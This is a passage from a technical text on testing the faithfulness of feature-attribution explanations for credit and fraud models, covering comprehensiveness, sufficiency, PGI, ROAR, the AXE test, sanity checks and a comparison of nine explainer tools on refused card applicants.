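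Both verdicts are correct. Suppose the lender refuses anyone more than 3.5 above the reference. An applicant who cleared the delinquency and reduced the utilisation would drop to 2.5 and get the loan, but one who fixed the delinquency and the inquiries would still be at 4 and be refused. Someone whose only problems were a delinquency and inquiries would be at 5.5 and refused, which isn't true of someone with only a delinquency and high utilisation. Comprehensiveness therefore suits an applicant who wants to know what to fix, while sufficiency suits a lender who wants to show that the stated reasons justify the refusal.

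Only interactions between inputs can make comprehensiveness and sufficiency disagree in this way. Without interactions, the two measures would add up to the whole gap for any list, so a list that did better on one would also do better on the other. They do add up to the whole gap of 9.5 for the list of delinquency and inquiries, but they add up to 13.5 for utilisation and delinquency.

An insertion curve extends sufficiency to lists of every length. It starts from the reference profile and restores the applicant's values in order of importance, and a larger area is better:

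insertion area = Σ over k from 0 to n of s(x|Sₖ)

| Order | Deletion area (lower is better) | Insertion area (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Delinquency, inquiries, utilisation, history (Shapley) | 20.0 | 23.5 |
| Utilisation, history, delinquency, inquiries (one-at-a-time) | 23.0 | 20.5 |
| Utilisation, delinquency, inquiries, history | 17.5 | 18.0 |
| Average of all orders | 20.4 | 20.4 |

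The order with the best deletion area has the worst insertion area in the table, well below chance. The one-at-a-time figures had a perfect correlation for single resets but do worse than chance on deletion, because resetting the history has no effect once the utilisation is back to normal.

An area is hard to interpret without knowing the average for a random order. Hama and colleagues measure each curve against a straight line between its endpoints. For a model without interactions, a random order then scores zero on average. In this example, the line has an area of 23.75, and even the best insertion order falls short of it. The researchers prove that if the insertion and deletion results are added together, a random order again averages zero, whatever the interactions. The combined score is the insertion area minus the deletion area, which is 3.5 for the Shapley order, −2.5 for the one-at-a-time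 order and 0.5 for the remaining one. The Shapley order scores highest, but adding the results this way is appropriate only if the reader cares equally about both questions.

The prediction gap on unimportant features, or PGU, is the counterpart of PGI. It adds noise to everything outside the top k, and a low value is good:

PGU = E over x″ of | s(x) − s(x″) |

Here x″ is the record with noise added to the inputs that the explanation ranks low. PGU changes these inputs only slightly, whereas sufficiency removes them. A low PGU therefore shows that small changes to them hardly matter, which is a weaker claim than that the prediction would stay about the same without them.

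Infidelity can disagree with both comprehensiveness and sufficiency too. The proof by Shanklin and colleagues, mentioned earlier, uses a model of four on-off inputs whose score never falls when an input switches on. It compares three sets of attributions for the same prediction:

| Attributions | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
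|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

A different explanation scores best on each test. The infidelity column comes from resetting one input at a time, and the other two columns use the top two inputs. This example shows that the tests can reverse each other's rankings, but not that they often do.

### Settings that can change the verdict

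After choosing a test, the evaluator still has to choose several settings. Velmurugan, Ouyang and colleagues (2024) reviewed 65 studies in *Developing Guidelines for Functionally-Grounded Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence using Tabular Data* and warned that faithfulness results often change when researchers adjust the evaluation's parameters. A reported result may therefore reflect the test more than the explanation.

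The replacement value is probably the most important setting. Suppose the reference profile has the same high utilisation as the applicant but a long credit history. The gap is still 9.5, but resetting utilisation now does nothing and resetting history removes 4. Comprehensiveness for utilisation and delinquency, previously the highest of any pair, drops from 7 to 3, while delinquency and inquiries stay at 5.5. The interaction also disappears from the comparison, so if the explainer uses the new reference too, the Shapley values match the one-at-a-time figures (4 for history, 0 for utilisation, 3 for delinquency and 2.5 for inquiries). If the explainer keeps the old reference while the test uses the new one, the explanation scores lower because the two references differ.

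Bhatt and colleagues mention two common choices of reference, the average of the training data and a record whose score is close to zero. Setting inputs to zero is riskier because zero can be far from neutral, as zero months of credit history is to a lender. Hama and colleagues used real records as references when they tested explanations of house prices in Bangalore. For each house, they found the 20 closest houses that differed from it in at least 12 inputs, then chose the one whose predicted price differed most. This makes the test demanding, but it also gives every house its own reference, which a report should disclose.

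Changing the number of named inputs can also reverse a result. With two reasons, the top of the Shapley ranking (delinquency and inquiries) did better on sufficiency. With three, the Shapley list adds either utilisation or history. Neither contributes anything without the other, so the list's sufficiency stays at 4. A list of history, utilisation and delinquency does better, at 2.5. If a notice will give four reasons, the evaluator should test lists of four, because averaging over every length gives weight to lists that no applicant will receive.

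When a test resets groups of inputs, the report should also say how many groups the evaluator tried. The thirty inputs in the fraud data described earlier can form 142,506 different groups of five. Bhatt and colleagues sample groups at random and acknowledge that the estimate may be inaccurate.

The size of the change matters most for PGI and PGU. Agarwal and colleagues scale the inputs to run from 0 to 1, add noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and make 100 noisy copies of each application. They flip yes-or-no inputs 8% of the time, which gives the same average change as the noise. Treating the applicant's four factors as yes-or-no inputs and flipping only the named ones at this rate gives an average change in log-odds of 0.61 for history and utilisation, 0.56 for utilisation and delinquency, and 0.44 for delinquency and inquiries. History and utilisation rank first here, but they ranked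 last of these three pairs when the test reset both inputs completely. At a flip rate of 8%, history and utilisation rarely change together, so the test counts their joint effect almost twice.

Small noise may also explain a result in OpenXAI. On a dataset of home-equity loan applications, with a logistic regression, LIME and the plain gradient both had a PGI of 0.076. SHAP had 0.045, not much better than random attributions at 0.039. Small noise mainly measures the slope of the model's score, which the gradient gives directly, while SHAP attributions also depend on how far the applicant is from the reference profile. The low PGI shows that SHAP is a poor guide to slopes, not that it is nearly random.

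Noise can also be too small to have any effect. Rawal and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts 1 whenever input X₁ is positive and ignores X₂. At the point (2, 2), noise of 0.1 practically never makes X₁ negative, so an explanation that names X₁ and one that names X₂ both score zero, though only X₁ matters. The five-input scorecard has the same problem, because moving the 16-point borrower's utilisation from 60% to 50% or 70% leaves the risk at 26.8%. Rawal and colleagues argue that nobody can tune the size of the noise without already knowing which explanation is right. Their objection is fair for a general-purpose benchmark but weaker for a test with a definite use. For a refusal notice, the relevant change is the distance between the applicant and a reference near the approval threshold, which an evaluator can set before seeing any explanation.

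The test results, like the attributions, depend on whether the score is expressed as a probability or in log-odds. DeYoung and colleagues and OpenXAI use probabilities, while the Wells Fargo procedure uses log-odds. Suppose the reference profile has log-odds of −4, a risk of 1.8%. The refused applicant then has log-odds of 5.5, a risk of 99.6%. Adding the delinquency to the reference profile raises the risk by 25 percentage points, but removing it from the applicant's record lowers the risk by only 7. Both changes shift the log-odds by 3. So a factor whose effect on the log-odds is independent of the other factors still interacts with them when the score is a probability.

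For a single applicant and list length, the choice between log-odds and probability can't change which list has the better comprehensiveness or sufficiency, because a higher log-odds always means a higher probability. The choice can change infidelity, correlations and averages over applicants. Infidelity makes no sense if the attributions are in log-odds and the score changes are in probability. Averages on the probability scale give little weight to applicants with extreme scores, whose predicted risk hardly changes even when an important input does.

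Comprehensiveness uses the signed change in score, whereas PGI and PGU use its absolute size. PGI needs the absolute size because its noise pushes the score both up and down, so the signed changes would largely cancel out. The difference matters when some inputs count in the applicant's favour. Suppose this applicant also had savings that lowered the log-odds by 5. An explanation that named only the savings would get −5 from a signed test and 5 from an absolute one. The signed test is right for a refusal notice because the savings were not a reason to refuse. The absolute test would suit a fraud analyst better, because the analyst needs evidence on both sides. But the effects of the savings and the delinquency partly cancel in the absolute test when both are reset together. The score then changes by only 2, less than when the delinquency alone is reset. Testing the evidence for and against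 the applicant separately avoids this.

Finally, the evaluator has to average the scores over applicants. Agarwal and colleagues average over the first 1,000 records in each test set and report standard errors, which measure the precision of the average but not how much explanations vary in quality between applicants. In fraud detection, the average can hide complete failure on the fraudulent applications. If 1% of applications are fraudulent and an explainer scores 0.90 on the legitimate ones and zero on the fraudulent ones, its average is still 0.89. A lender should therefore report scores for refused and approved applicants separately. If it combines them in a signed test, it has to reverse the sign of the score for approved applicants, because a good explanation of an approval names inputs whose removal raises the predicted risk.

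Agarwal and colleagues also compared averages between groups of people. On an income-prediction dataset, they found that PGU differed between men and women for several explainers, most notably SHAP and a method that multiplies each input by its gradient. A lender whose explanations score well on average could still be giving one group less faithful reasons than another.

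## Unrealistic test inputs and a test that uses only real records

Tests that alter an applicant's record run the model on applications that nobody submitted, and some of these could not exist. Suppose an applicant has eight credit cards with a combined limit of $40,000, and the reference profile has no cards. Resetting only the number of cards creates a record with a $40,000 limit and no cards. The model will still return a score, but its training data contained nothing similar, so the score may have little to do with how it scores real applicants.

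*Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a model that uses both gender and pregnancy. A test that shuffles pregnancy status among the records runs the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women. Hooker and Mentch also simulated an outcome that depends on one input, x₁, but not on a second input, x₂. The two inputs have a correlation of 0.9. They trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, on 200 such records. Where x₁ and x₂ are similar, as in nearly all the data, x₂ has little effect on the forest's predictions. Hardly any records have a high x₁ and a low x₂, so in that region some trees base their predictions on records where both inputs are high, and others on records where both are low. Changing x₂ alone can move a record into this nearly empty region and change the prediction.

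The test's result is literally correct, because the forest does respond to x₂ there, but it doesn't show that x₂ matters to the forest's predictions for real records.

The distortion can be very large. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, fitted a regression with interaction terms to Boston house values, which average about 22.5 thousand dollars. In the same units, the model predicted 6.0 for one house, yet SHAP attributed 448 to the local tax rate. The model's prediction for one of the artificial records used to calculate that figure was −1,000. Extrapolation affected a random forest trained on the same data much less, probably because a tree can only return values stored in its leaves, while a regression's predictions have no such limit. A boosted credit model is also made of trees, so its scores for impossible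 applicants will tend to look reasonable, which makes the problem harder to notice.

### Why financial records are vulnerable

Lenders calculate many inputs from the same few facts. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, studied a mortgage-default model whose 28 inputs were the means, maximums, minimums and measures of spread of six daily series, such as the checking-account balance and the number of transactions. If a test changes the maximum balance but not the mean, the maximum can end up below the mean. Most pairs of inputs were nearly uncorrelated, but some groups were highly correlated.

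Correlated inputs also make the explanations hard to read. According to *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring*, SHAP sometimes gives one of two highly correlated features a positive value and the other a negative one. The paper's remedy is to drop the lower-ranked feature of each such pair, unless it is among the ten most important. This reduces the problem before testing starts, but it requires training a new model.

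Some evidence suggests that unfamiliar inputs make faithfulness tests, as well as explanations, less reliable. *AttributionLab* (2023) used image models with known workings and found that deletion and insertion tests agreed less with the correct answer when the replacement values were absent from the model's training data.

### What happens when a test removes utilisation

The three main remedies change the question being asked as well as how realistic the records are. Suppose a model uses only utilisation, but the applicant's record also contains a balance of $6,000 and a limit of $10,000. The reference profile has a balance of $2,000 and the same limit.

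| How the test removes utilisation (60%) | Result | Question answered |
|---|---|---|
| Reset it alone to 20% | The score falls, but the record is impossible | Does the model respond to this field? |
| Redraw it to fit the other fields | No change, because the balance and limit fix it at 60% | Does the field add anything to the others? |
| Reset balance, limit and utilisation together | The score falls, and the record is possible | Does revolving credit matter? |
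| Retrain without it | Accuracy hardly falls, because the new model can use the balance and limit | Does good prediction require this field? |

The second row is perhaps the most surprising. Utilisation is the only input the model uses, yet removing it has no effect in a test restricted to realistic records.

**Conditional replacement** draws the new value from what is plausible given the applicant's other inputs. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that this requires a second model to estimate how the inputs vary together, and that model also needs checking. The method of Aas and colleagues gives more weight to training records that resemble the applicant when it conditions on only a few inputs, and assumes a normal distribution when it conditions on more. In a simulation with ten skewed inputs, this cut the average error from 1.18 for ordinary SHAP to 0.20. However, they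 measured the error against conditional Shapley values, and a lender who wants to know which fields the model responds to has no reason to treat those as the truth.

The choice of method can reverse an explanation. For one customer in the mortgage data, the group of inputs that raised the predicted risk most under the conditional method lowered it most under ordinary SHAP.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that neither approach is right in general. Conditional values suit a scientist who wants to learn about the world and cares little about the particular model. Interventional values, which ignore the correlations, suit an applicant who wants to know why the bank's model rejected their application.

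Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, then reset each applicant's features to their averages in the order ranked by either interventional or conditional Shapley values. The interventional order lowered the predicted log-odds of default much faster. But in a logistic regression, the interventional values are exactly the changes in log-odds that those resets produce, so the conditional order could not have done better and the result is weaker evidence than it looks. The better argument for interventional values here is legal, because a US refusal notice may name only factors that the lender's system scored, and conditional values can assign importance to a factor that it didn't score.

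Sudjianto and Burakov use a simpler method, **group replacement**, which switches whole blocks of related fields between the applicant's values and those of a real approved applicant, so the identities within each block still hold. In *groupShapley*, Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021) suggest grouping inputs by either meaning or correlation. They say there is no gold standard for grouping and that comparing several groupings may help.

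Grouping fields loses detail, since a group's contribution doesn't show which of its fields was responsible. Impossible combinations can still occur across groups. If delinquencies and file age are in separate groups, the test may create a record with a missed payment from five years ago on a credit file opened last year.

Retraining the model on altered records makes the altered test records resemble its training data. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) does this with a method called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). ROAR replaces the inputs the explainer ranks highest in every training and test record with an uninformative value, trains a new model from scratch, and measures how far accuracy falls, with a larger fall giving the explainer a better score.

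Hooker and colleagues' experiments with photographs show why retraining matters. Blanking a random 90% of the pixels reduced an existing model's accuracy from 76.7% to 0.5%. A model retrained on the blanked photographs still reached 63.5%, so most of the original fall occurred because the blanked images were unlike the model's training data, rather than because information was lost. The full benchmark required 540 modified datasets and five trained models for every combination of explainer and level of removal. A boosted credit model takes far less time to train than an image model, but the lender would still have to generate an explanation for every training record.

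For a lender, the bigger drawback is that ROAR doesn't test the model that made the decision. It measures how much information about the outcome is left in the data. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until all of a set of redundant inputs have been removed, so they remove inputs in stages and look for a sudden drop. The blanks can also reveal what was removed. If an explainer ranks delinquency first only for people who have one, the retrained model can learn that a blank in that field means a delinquency.

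A better ROAR score doesn't prove that an explanation is better either. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) processed image explanations in ways that could not add information about the model, yet the scores often improved. They attribute this to ROAR's bias toward blurry explanations. Blurriness has no obvious counterpart in a loan application, but the general warning still applies.

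### Do perturbation tests favour LIME and SHAP?

Rawal and colleagues object to artificial records for another reason. They argue that an evaluation shouldn't share the assumptions of the explainers it evaluates, and that perturbation tests do. Many such tests measure how well the attributions φ predict the model's score s on altered records x′ near the applicant x:

loss = average over x and x′ of F( s(x′), s(x) + φ · (x′ − x) )

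F measures the gap between the actual and predicted scores. Anyone could build an explainer that picks the φ with the smallest loss, and it would by definition score best on the test. If F is the squared gap and x′ comes from random noise around the applicant, that explainer is essentially LIME. Other choices of x′ give the gradient or SHAP, much as Yeh and colleagues proved for infidelity.

Rawal and colleagues extend the argument to PGI, which they regard as nearly interchangeable with LIME because it also uses random noise. This step is less convincing, because PGI uses only the ranking of the attributions, to decide which inputs to disturb, and never compares the model's score with a prediction from them. The OpenXAI results for home-equity loans only partly fit the argument, since LIME and the gradient did well on PGI but SHAP did little better than random attributions. However, PGI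 does rely on the model's behaviour at artificial records, as LIME and SHAP do, so it is vulnerable when the behaviour there is unusual.

### AXE, a test without artificial records

Rawal and colleagues' alternative is called AXE, short for "ground-truth agnostic explanation evaluation". It rests on the idea that a good explanation should help someone predict what the model will do. The evaluator chooses a number of features n and a number of neighbours k, and then does the following for each applicant:

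1. Take the n features with the largest attributions in absolute size.
2. Ignore all the other features, and find the k records in the dataset that are closest to the applicant on those n.
3. Look up the model's decisions on those k records and take the majority.
4. Check whether this matches the model's decision on the applicant.

The score is the share of applicants for whom it matches:

AXE = (1/N) × Σ over i of 1[ ŷᵢ = m(xᵢ) ]

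N is the number of applicants, m(xᵢ) is the model's decision on applicant i, ŷᵢ is the neighbours' majority decision, and the bracket equals 1 if the two decisions match and 0 otherwise. AXE tests an explanation of the model because the target is the model's decision, not whether the borrower eventually defaulted. To avoid choosing n, the evaluator can compute the score for every n and take the area under the curve. The search for neighbours should exclude the applicant's own record, since with k = 1 it would match itself.

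AXE distinguishes the correct explanation from the incorrect one in the earlier example, where the model uses only X₁ and PGI was zero under small noise. Nearly all records with a similar X₁ get the same prediction, so an explanation that names X₁ scores about 1.0. Records with a similar X₂ are evenly split between the two predictions, so an explanation that names X₂ scores about 0.5.

The main experiment used three datasets: German Credit, COMPAS (on reoffending) and Communities and Crime. The models based their decisions on gender or race but were altered so that LIME or SHAP would name a harmless feature instead. Rawal and colleagues wrote the explanations by hand, some naming the protected feature and others a decoy, and checked which kind each test scored higher. AXE scored the correct explanation above the decoys in all ten cases, some of which had two decoys. PGI failed in three cases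 and PGU in seven.

On the German Credit dataset, with a model altered to mislead LIME, the correct explanation scored 1.000 on AXE and the decoy scored 0.680. On PGI they scored 0.032 and 0.148, so a lender relying on PGI would have preferred the decoy, which concealed the discrimination.

The count favors PGI and PGU because the check leaves out explanations that name any other feature. Rawal and colleagues also report the average score of these explanations. When it is included, the correct explanation comes first outright in only four of the ten cases on PGI and two on PGU. It still comes first in all ten on AXE.

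### Where AXE goes wrong

The experiment was also easy for AXE because each model's decisions on real records depended on a single feature, which is rare in credit models. People who were alike on that feature therefore almost always got the same decision.

AXE ignores signs because it selects features by absolute size. An explanation that presents an applicant's savings as a reason for refusal scores the same as one that correctly counts them in the applicant's favour. This is a serious omission for a refusal notice, so the evaluator needs a separate test of signs.

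A more basic problem is that AXE can reward a feature that the model never uses. Suppose a lender refuses anyone with utilisation above 50% and considers nothing else. Here are eight applicants:

| Applicant | Limit | Balance | Utilisation | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $10,000 | $1,000 | 10% | Approve |
| B | $10,000 | $2,000 | 20% | Approve |
| C | $10,000 | $3,000 | 30% | Approve |
| D | $5,000 | $2,400 | 48% | Approve |
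| E | $15,000 | $7,800 | 52% | Refuse |
| F | $10,000 | $7,000 | 70% | Refuse |
| G | $10,000 | $8,000 | 80% | Refuse |
| H | $10,000 | $9,000 | 90% | Refuse |

With n = 1 and k = 1, if the explanations list utilisation, D and E are each other's nearest neighbours and both predictions are wrong. The other six are right, so the score is 0.75. If the explanations list the balance instead, D's nearest neighbour is B, E's is G, and all eight predictions are right. The false explanations therefore score 1.00, higher than the true ones.

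With thousands of applicants, the score for utilisation would rise towards 1, because nearly everyone would have a close neighbour on the same side of the cutoff. But the balance would still score well if most customers had similar credit limits, and a gap of a point or two between the two explanations would be easy to dismiss.

A crude reset shows that the model relies on F's utilisation field rather than the balance. Lowering the balance to $2,000 and leaving utilisation at 70% changes nothing, while lowering only the utilisation field to 20% gets F approved. Both altered records are impossible, but the test needs them because the two features always move together in real records. A lender should therefore use both kinds of test. An explanation that does well on AXE but fails the reset probably names a feature that only moves with the one the model uses. If it passes the reset but does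 badly on AXE, the model may respond to the named feature only in unrealistic records.

The weakness also affects AXE's ability to catch explanations that hide discrimination, the use Rawal and colleagues recommend for it. If a model based its decisions on age, an explanation that named the length of the credit history might score nearly as well as the correct one, because older people tend to have longer histories. The ten cases don't test this. The decoys scored between 0.68 and 0.77 on AXE and the correct explanations at least 0.95, so none of the decoys was a close stand-in for the protected feature.

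In fraud detection, an average AXE score can mislead, as averages can on the earlier tests. If a model flags 6% of applications, neighbours chosen using an irrelevant feature will usually be ones the model didn't flag. An explanation based on that feature will therefore score about 0.94 overall, but close to zero on the flagged applications.

Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, have since applied AXE to choosing among models that predict about equally well but may work differently. They repeat the ten-case experiment and conclude that AXE can determine when a model uses protected attributes. The utilisation example suggests that this conclusion is too strong. There seems to be no published reply or independent test of AXE so far. An informative test would repeat the experiment with decoys that are strongly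 correlated with the protected feature.

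## Checking the tests and comparing the tools

On AXE, the balance scored higher than utilisation, even though the lender's model never used the balance. That mistake was easy to spot because the model was a single rule. Evaluators can look for such mistakes by trying a test on cases where they already know something about the right answer, such as a model with visible workings, explanations made of random numbers, or a model with scrambled weights.

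### Models with visible workings

Agarwal and colleagues took the first approach with credit data in 2022, when they built OpenXAI. Its first release had three credit datasets: German Credit (1,000 applicants), HELOC (9,871 home-equity applications) and Give Me Some Credit (102,209 borrowers). Each came with a logistic regression and a neural network, but not the boosted trees that lenders often use. *OpenHEXAI* (2024) adapted the collection for user studies.

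For the logistic regressions, Agarwal and colleagues treated the coefficients as the correct explanation and counted how many of each explainer's top-ranked inputs were also top-ranked by the coefficients. In *A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers*, Carmichael and Scheirer (2021) used models that add up separate effects, so each effect's contribution to an applicant's score is known exactly. They measured error by cosine distance, which is 0 when the explained contributions point in the same direction as the true ones and 1 when the two are unrelated. On HELOC, the two approaches gave nearly opposite results.

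| Explainer | Overlap with coefficients, logistic regression (higher is better) | Distance from true contributions, additive model (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.195 | 0.003 |
| LIME | 0.910 | 0.949 |

SHAP did badly in the first column because it measures something different from what that column tests. In a linear model, its attribution is the coefficient multiplied by the applicant's distance from the average, so an input with a large coefficient gets an attribution of zero if the applicant is average on it. LIME did badly in the second column, probably because it fits a straight line, while the additive model was made of curves.

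The winners also had an advantage from the start. The gradient of a logistic regression is proportional to its coefficients, so the plain gradient scored a perfect 1.000 in the first test. Exact Shapley values would get a perfect score in the second. When an effect involves several inputs, Carmichael and Scheirer compare only the inputs' combined total. The refused applicant with four adverse factors had a joint effect of 4 from short history and high utilisation. Shapley values split it 2 and 2, but a split of 4 and 0, or 100 and −96, would also pass. The test therefore doesn't check how an explainer divides joint effects, which is where explainers differ most.

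Rawal and colleagues object that coefficients are the same for every applicant and that comparing rankings and signs can miss large differences between models. An explanation that gives X₁ and X₂ positive signs and ranks X₁ higher gets a perfect score whether the model's coefficients are 0.99 and 0.01 or 0.99 and 0.98.

An explainer that works on a simple model may fail on a complicated one. Carmichael and Scheirer generated 2,000 synthetic models and found that explainers' errors grew with the number of inputs and interactions, even for SHAP, which did best. They acknowledge that their method can expose a poor explainer but can't prove one faithful for all models. LIME returned explanations for only 39% of the synthetic models, and since it mostly failed on the harder ones, its average error looked better than it should have. A benchmark should report such failures alongside the errors.

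Synthetic data has a different problem, because a trained model may not follow the rule that generated the data. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of an outcome that depends only on inputs A and B, which are correlated with C and D. A model could predict accurately from C and D instead, and a benchmark would then mark a faithful explanation as wrong. They solved this by generating independent inputs in well-separated clusters, each with its own set of relevant inputs, and they prove that any accurate model trained on this data will follow the intended rule. But real credit inputs are far from independent, so success on this data is weak evidence that an explanation method can handle correlated inputs, which cause most of the errors.

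A rule-based model allows a more direct comparison. In *An Interpretable Loan Credit Evaluation Method Based on Rule Representation Learner*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023) used LendingClub loans to train a model that converts exactly into if-then rules. They used it to check Anchors, an explainer that looks for conditions under which a model nearly always makes the same prediction. For one applicant predicted to default, Anchors returned a loan amount of at least 9.5 (apparently on a log scale) as a condition. The researchers couldn't find this condition in the model's rules and concluded that post-hoc methods are unsuitable for high-stakes decisions.

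One applicant is too little evidence for such a broad conclusion, and Anchors may have been right. One of the rules printed in the paper favours certain borrowers with a loan amount below 9.2, so it doesn't apply to anyone at 9.5 or above. A condition can also reliably predict the model's output without being written into the model. A better test of Anchors would be to count how often other applicants who meet the condition get the same prediction.

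### Random explanations and scrambled models

Random explanations show what an explainer could score by guessing. On HELOC, SHAP and the coefficients put 60% of pairs of inputs in the same order, only 10 points above the 50% for random attributions. Two random lists of k inputs chosen from n share, on average, a fraction k/n of their inputs. With lists of four, that is 40% for the ten inputs of Give Me Some Credit, 17% for the 23 in HELOC, and 0.6% for a model with 652.

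Rawal and colleagues also use random explanations to check the tests. They argue that a good test should clearly separate random explanations from real ones, and they found that none of the eight earlier measures they compared did so reliably. PGI and PGU ranked the random explainer particularly high. Poor separation doesn't always mean the test is faulty, because SHAP can score close to random on measures that reward slopes.

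Random numbers are also too easy a baseline to beat, because an explainer could give every applicant the same list of generally important inputs and still do much better than chance. A stricter evaluator would use that fixed list as the baseline, or replace each named input with the input most correlated with it.

Scrambling a model's weights exposes an explanation method that lists the same features whatever the model has learned. The evaluator explains the same cases before and after scrambling and checks whether the explanations change. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) used this check on image classifiers. For a boosted-tree credit model, the evaluator could shuffle the values stored in the leaves of the trees.

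Suppose we change the scorecard by swapping the 9 points for a past delinquency with the 1 point for having eight or more credit lines. Our borrower has both, so the total is still 16 and the risk is still 26.8%, but the credit lines now matter far more than the delinquency. An explainer that still ranks delinquency first isn't describing the changed model. The swap can also check a faithfulness test such as comprehensiveness. Before the swap, removing the delinquency lowered the risk by 24.0 percentage points. After it, removing the delinquency lowers the total only from 16 points to 15, which leaves the risk at 26.8%, so an explanation that names only the delinquency no longer scores well, as it should.

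A changed explanation shows only that the explainer responds to the model, not that it describes the model correctly. An explainer that produced random numbers would also pass, because its output changes every time, so it makes sense to use the random floor as well. Explanations can also legitimately stay somewhat similar after scrambling, because an applicant with an extreme value on one input may get a large attribution for it under most sets of weights. There is also little to explain if the scrambled model gives everyone nearly the same score.

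### When faithfulness tests disagree

Researchers have also compared the tests with one another. Chan, Kong and Liang found in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* that different metrics rated different explanations as more faithful. Barr, Fatsi and colleagues reached the same conclusion in *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) for classification with tabular data, the kind that lenders use. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) notes that comparisons with a known truth are relatively scarce for tabular data. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning* (2026), a study of language models, found that two faithfulness metrics disagreed on 48% of the items in one question-answering dataset.

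Shanklin and colleagues point out that checking whether measures converge is useful when they estimate the same quantity in different ways. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency are different quantities, so they shouldn't be expected to converge, and it would be a mistake to settle conflicts between such measures by majority vote.

An evaluator can still test whether a metric is reliable without knowing the correct explanation, which makes the test practical for a bank. MetaQuantus, a tool from *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (2023), requires a metric's scores to stay about the same after a minor disturbance and to change after a disruptive one. In the paper's check of the tool on two deliberately bad metrics, the one designed not to respond to disruption failed the second requirement, and the one that returned random scores failed the first. However, a metric can meet both requirements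 and still be the wrong one for a refusal notice.

### How to measure agreement between explainers

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, turned from the tests to the explainers. They proposed six measures of how similar two explanations are. The simplest is the share of top-k features that two explanations e₁ and e₂ have in common:

feature agreement = | Tₖ(e₁) ∩ Tₖ(e₂) | / k

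The set Tₖ(e) contains the k inputs with the largest absolute attributions. Rank agreement counts a shared input only if it has the same position in both lists, and sign agreement only if it has the same sign in both. A fourth measure requires the same position and sign, and the other two compare rankings over a chosen set of inputs.

The applicant with four adverse factors shows how much depends on k. The Shapley order is delinquency, inquiries, utilisation, history. The one-at-a-time order is utilisation, history, delinquency, inquiries. (Utilisation and history tie under both methods, but listing them the other way round gives the same results.)

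| Inputs compared (k) | Feature agreement | Rank agreement | Sign agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

With k = 4 the lists contain every input, so feature agreement is bound to be perfect.

Krishna and colleagues found that explainers often disagree in practice and that the people who use them have no consistent way to resolve the disagreements. Explainers can even disagree on the sign of a feature's contribution. When Rawal and colleagues explained one patient's diabetes prediction, body-mass index counted as evidence against diabetes under SHAP but as evidence for diabetes under integrated gradients.

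### Nine tools on the same refused applicants

The most useful evidence for lenders comes from *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2023), a white paper that Blattner and Spiess produced at Stanford with FinRegLab, a nonprofit research centre. They tested commercial and open-source explainers on credit-bureau records of about 650,000 people who applied for a credit card in 2011–12. The models predicted serious delinquency, bankruptcy or a charge-off within two years.

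The researchers built four models. A logistic regression and a small neural network used 44 inputs, while a boosted model and a larger neural network used all 652. Given one defaulter and one non-defaulter, the two 652-input models ranked the defaulter as riskier 87% and 86% of the time, compared with 82% and 80% for the 44-input models.

Five companies' tools and four open-source tools then each produced four reasons for each of 3,000 "refused" applicants, those with a default risk above 10% according to the boosted model. Four of the nine tools picked the inputs with the largest positive SHAP values, meaning those that raised the predicted risk most. Two picked the inputs with the largest absolute SHAP values, and three used LIME.

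Blattner and Spiess tested faithfulness in two ways. The first test finds another real applicant with similar values on the four named inputs and checks whether the model would accept that person, much as the later AXE does. If the four inputs explain the refusal, the model should rarely accept the similar applicant. The second test changes the four inputs, generally in the applicant's favour, and measures how far the predicted risk falls. Both tests use four random inputs as a lower benchmark, and the second also compares the named inputs with the inputs most correlated with them.

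| Reasons chosen by | Similar applicants accepted, larger models | Change in risk, larger models | Similar applicants accepted, logistic regression | Change in risk, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest positive SHAP values | 4% | −4 points | 9% | −7 points |
| LIME | 28% | +1 point | 18% | −12 points |
| Random choice | 33% | 0 | 27% | +1 point |

On the larger models, the tools that used positive SHAP values did best on both tests, and their reasons always did better than the correlated inputs. LIME was barely better than chance. On the logistic regression, SHAP still did better with similar applicants, but changing LIME's reasons lowered the risk more, so a lender's choice between them would depend on both the model and the test.

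The way a tool turned attributions into reasons also mattered a lot. The larger models accepted 3–6% of similar applicants when the tool used positive SHAP values, but 15–24% when it ranked SHAP values by absolute size, which can select inputs that helped the applicant. Two of the three LIME tools also had this flaw, so the comparison is somewhat unfair to LIME. But the flaw can't fully explain LIME's results, because 20% of similar applicants were accepted even with the best LIME tool. Whether a tool was commercial or open-source made little difference.

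Even good reasons explained only part of a refusal. For the larger models, changing the four inputs brought at most 15% of applicants under the 10% cutoff. Some applicants were far above it, and any four inputs have a limited effect in a model with hundreds of correlated ones. The results also have no absolute scale, so Blattner and Spiess say they can compare tools with one another and with the floors, but can't confirm that the named inputs were the most important ones. They also couldn't test the wording of actual notices, because the data provider had masked some input names.

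They measured agreement by counting how many of the four reasons two tools shared for the same applicant.

| Pairs of tools | Logistic regression | Larger models |
|---|---|---|
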